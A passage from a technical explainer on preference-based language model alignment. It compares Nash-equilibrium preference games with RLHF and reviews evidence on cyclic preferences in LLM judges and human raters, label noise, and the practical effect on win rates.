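Another objection is that the equilibrium does not represent opinions in proportion to their support. If 51% of raters prefer y₁ to y₂, the unpenalised equilibrium policy always returns y₁. Shi and colleagues ask whether another payoff could reproduce a target distribution. For Bradley–Terry preferences, they discuss the target π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which would give y₁ a probability of 0.51 here. Reproducing this target is known as preference matching.

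Provably, no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can make the target the unique equilibrium in every case. The payoff has to use the same formula however many responses there are, since developers can't count the possible responses to a prompt.

This theorem also concerns games without a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the equilibrium of the regularised game with logit payoff is exactly π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). The penalty therefore makes preference matching possible in this special case, but a language model's reference policy is far from uniform.

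When there is no Condorcet winner, the unpenalised equilibrium mixes several responses. The mixture depends on which responses beat which others, not on the share of people who like each one, though Liu and colleagues see it as a way to preserve minority preferences. They give an example where the Smith set has four responses and the equilibrium never uses one of them.

### Are real preferences cyclic?

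Much of the available evidence concerns language models that act as judges, which are relevant because they often supply the comparisons for online training. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two GPT models to compare answers from four groups of three models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 on two public preference datasets.

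| Source | Judge | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% |

Deciding each pair by a coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's result is close to chance. Xu and colleagues trace part of the problem to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when it compared the three models of similar quality. Averaged over all instructions, its judgements of 20 models contained no cycle. That is reassuring for leaderboards, but the preference game compares responses to individual prompts, where cycles did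 occur.

For human raters, labelling errors make real cycles hard to detect. Suppose the true preferences form a consistent ranking and each label independently agrees with it with probability q. Three labels then form a cycle with probability

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that purely human annotation reached 81% agreement on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. If labels matched a true ranking that often, 15% to 18% of triples would look cyclic even if there were no real cycles. Developers would need about 100 ratings of the same pair to distinguish a 60% majority from an even split, and a cycle involves at least three pairs. The Skywork team instead corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles contradicting its trusted reward model, which removes noise but could also remove real cycles.

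Researchers have also built artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests preference models on four cyclic datasets of 216 to 363 cases. The cycles come from changing the criterion between comparisons, so one response may beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar construction. High accuracy on such data shows that a model can represent cycles but is not evidence that raters have cyclic preferences when they judge overall quality.

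A group of raters can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's cyclic choices can similarly come from a mixture of consistent orderings. Whether a cycle comes from such a mixture or from an incoherent judge does not matter for the preference game, because its payoff uses only the average preferences.

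Counting cycles also understates how often the Bradley–Terry model fails. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive overall. The five-rater example has no cycle, yet RLHF and the equilibrium lead to different responses.

### How large is the practical difference?

Even a strong cycle may have little effect on win rates. In the cyclic example at τ = 0.1, with uniform offline data for IPO, raters would prefer the equilibrium policy's response to the IPO policy's only 50.1% of the time. The equilibrium policy mainly protects against the worst opponent, which would win 52.6% of the time against it and 55.8% against the IPO policy, but a deployed model does not usually face an opponent trained to beat it.

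Cycles among responses of similar quality matter even less. If no response in the cycle is preferred to another more than 52% of the time, a policy that chooses only among those responses loses at most 52% of its comparisons with any other such policy.

Cycles alone therefore probably change the average win rate on ordinary prompts by well under one percentage point. This is a rough estimate based on small examples and on error rates for model judges. It is consistent with Munos and colleagues' finding that a preference model predicted raters' choices only about two points better than a reward model.

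A mismatch between the data and the policy can matter much more. In the example with responses a, b and c, RLHF and offline DPO choose b even though users prefer a to b 70% of the time. Developers could correct this by comparing responses drawn from the current policy, without solving the preference game. Most of those comparisons would initially be between a and b, so online DPO would also learn to favour a over b.
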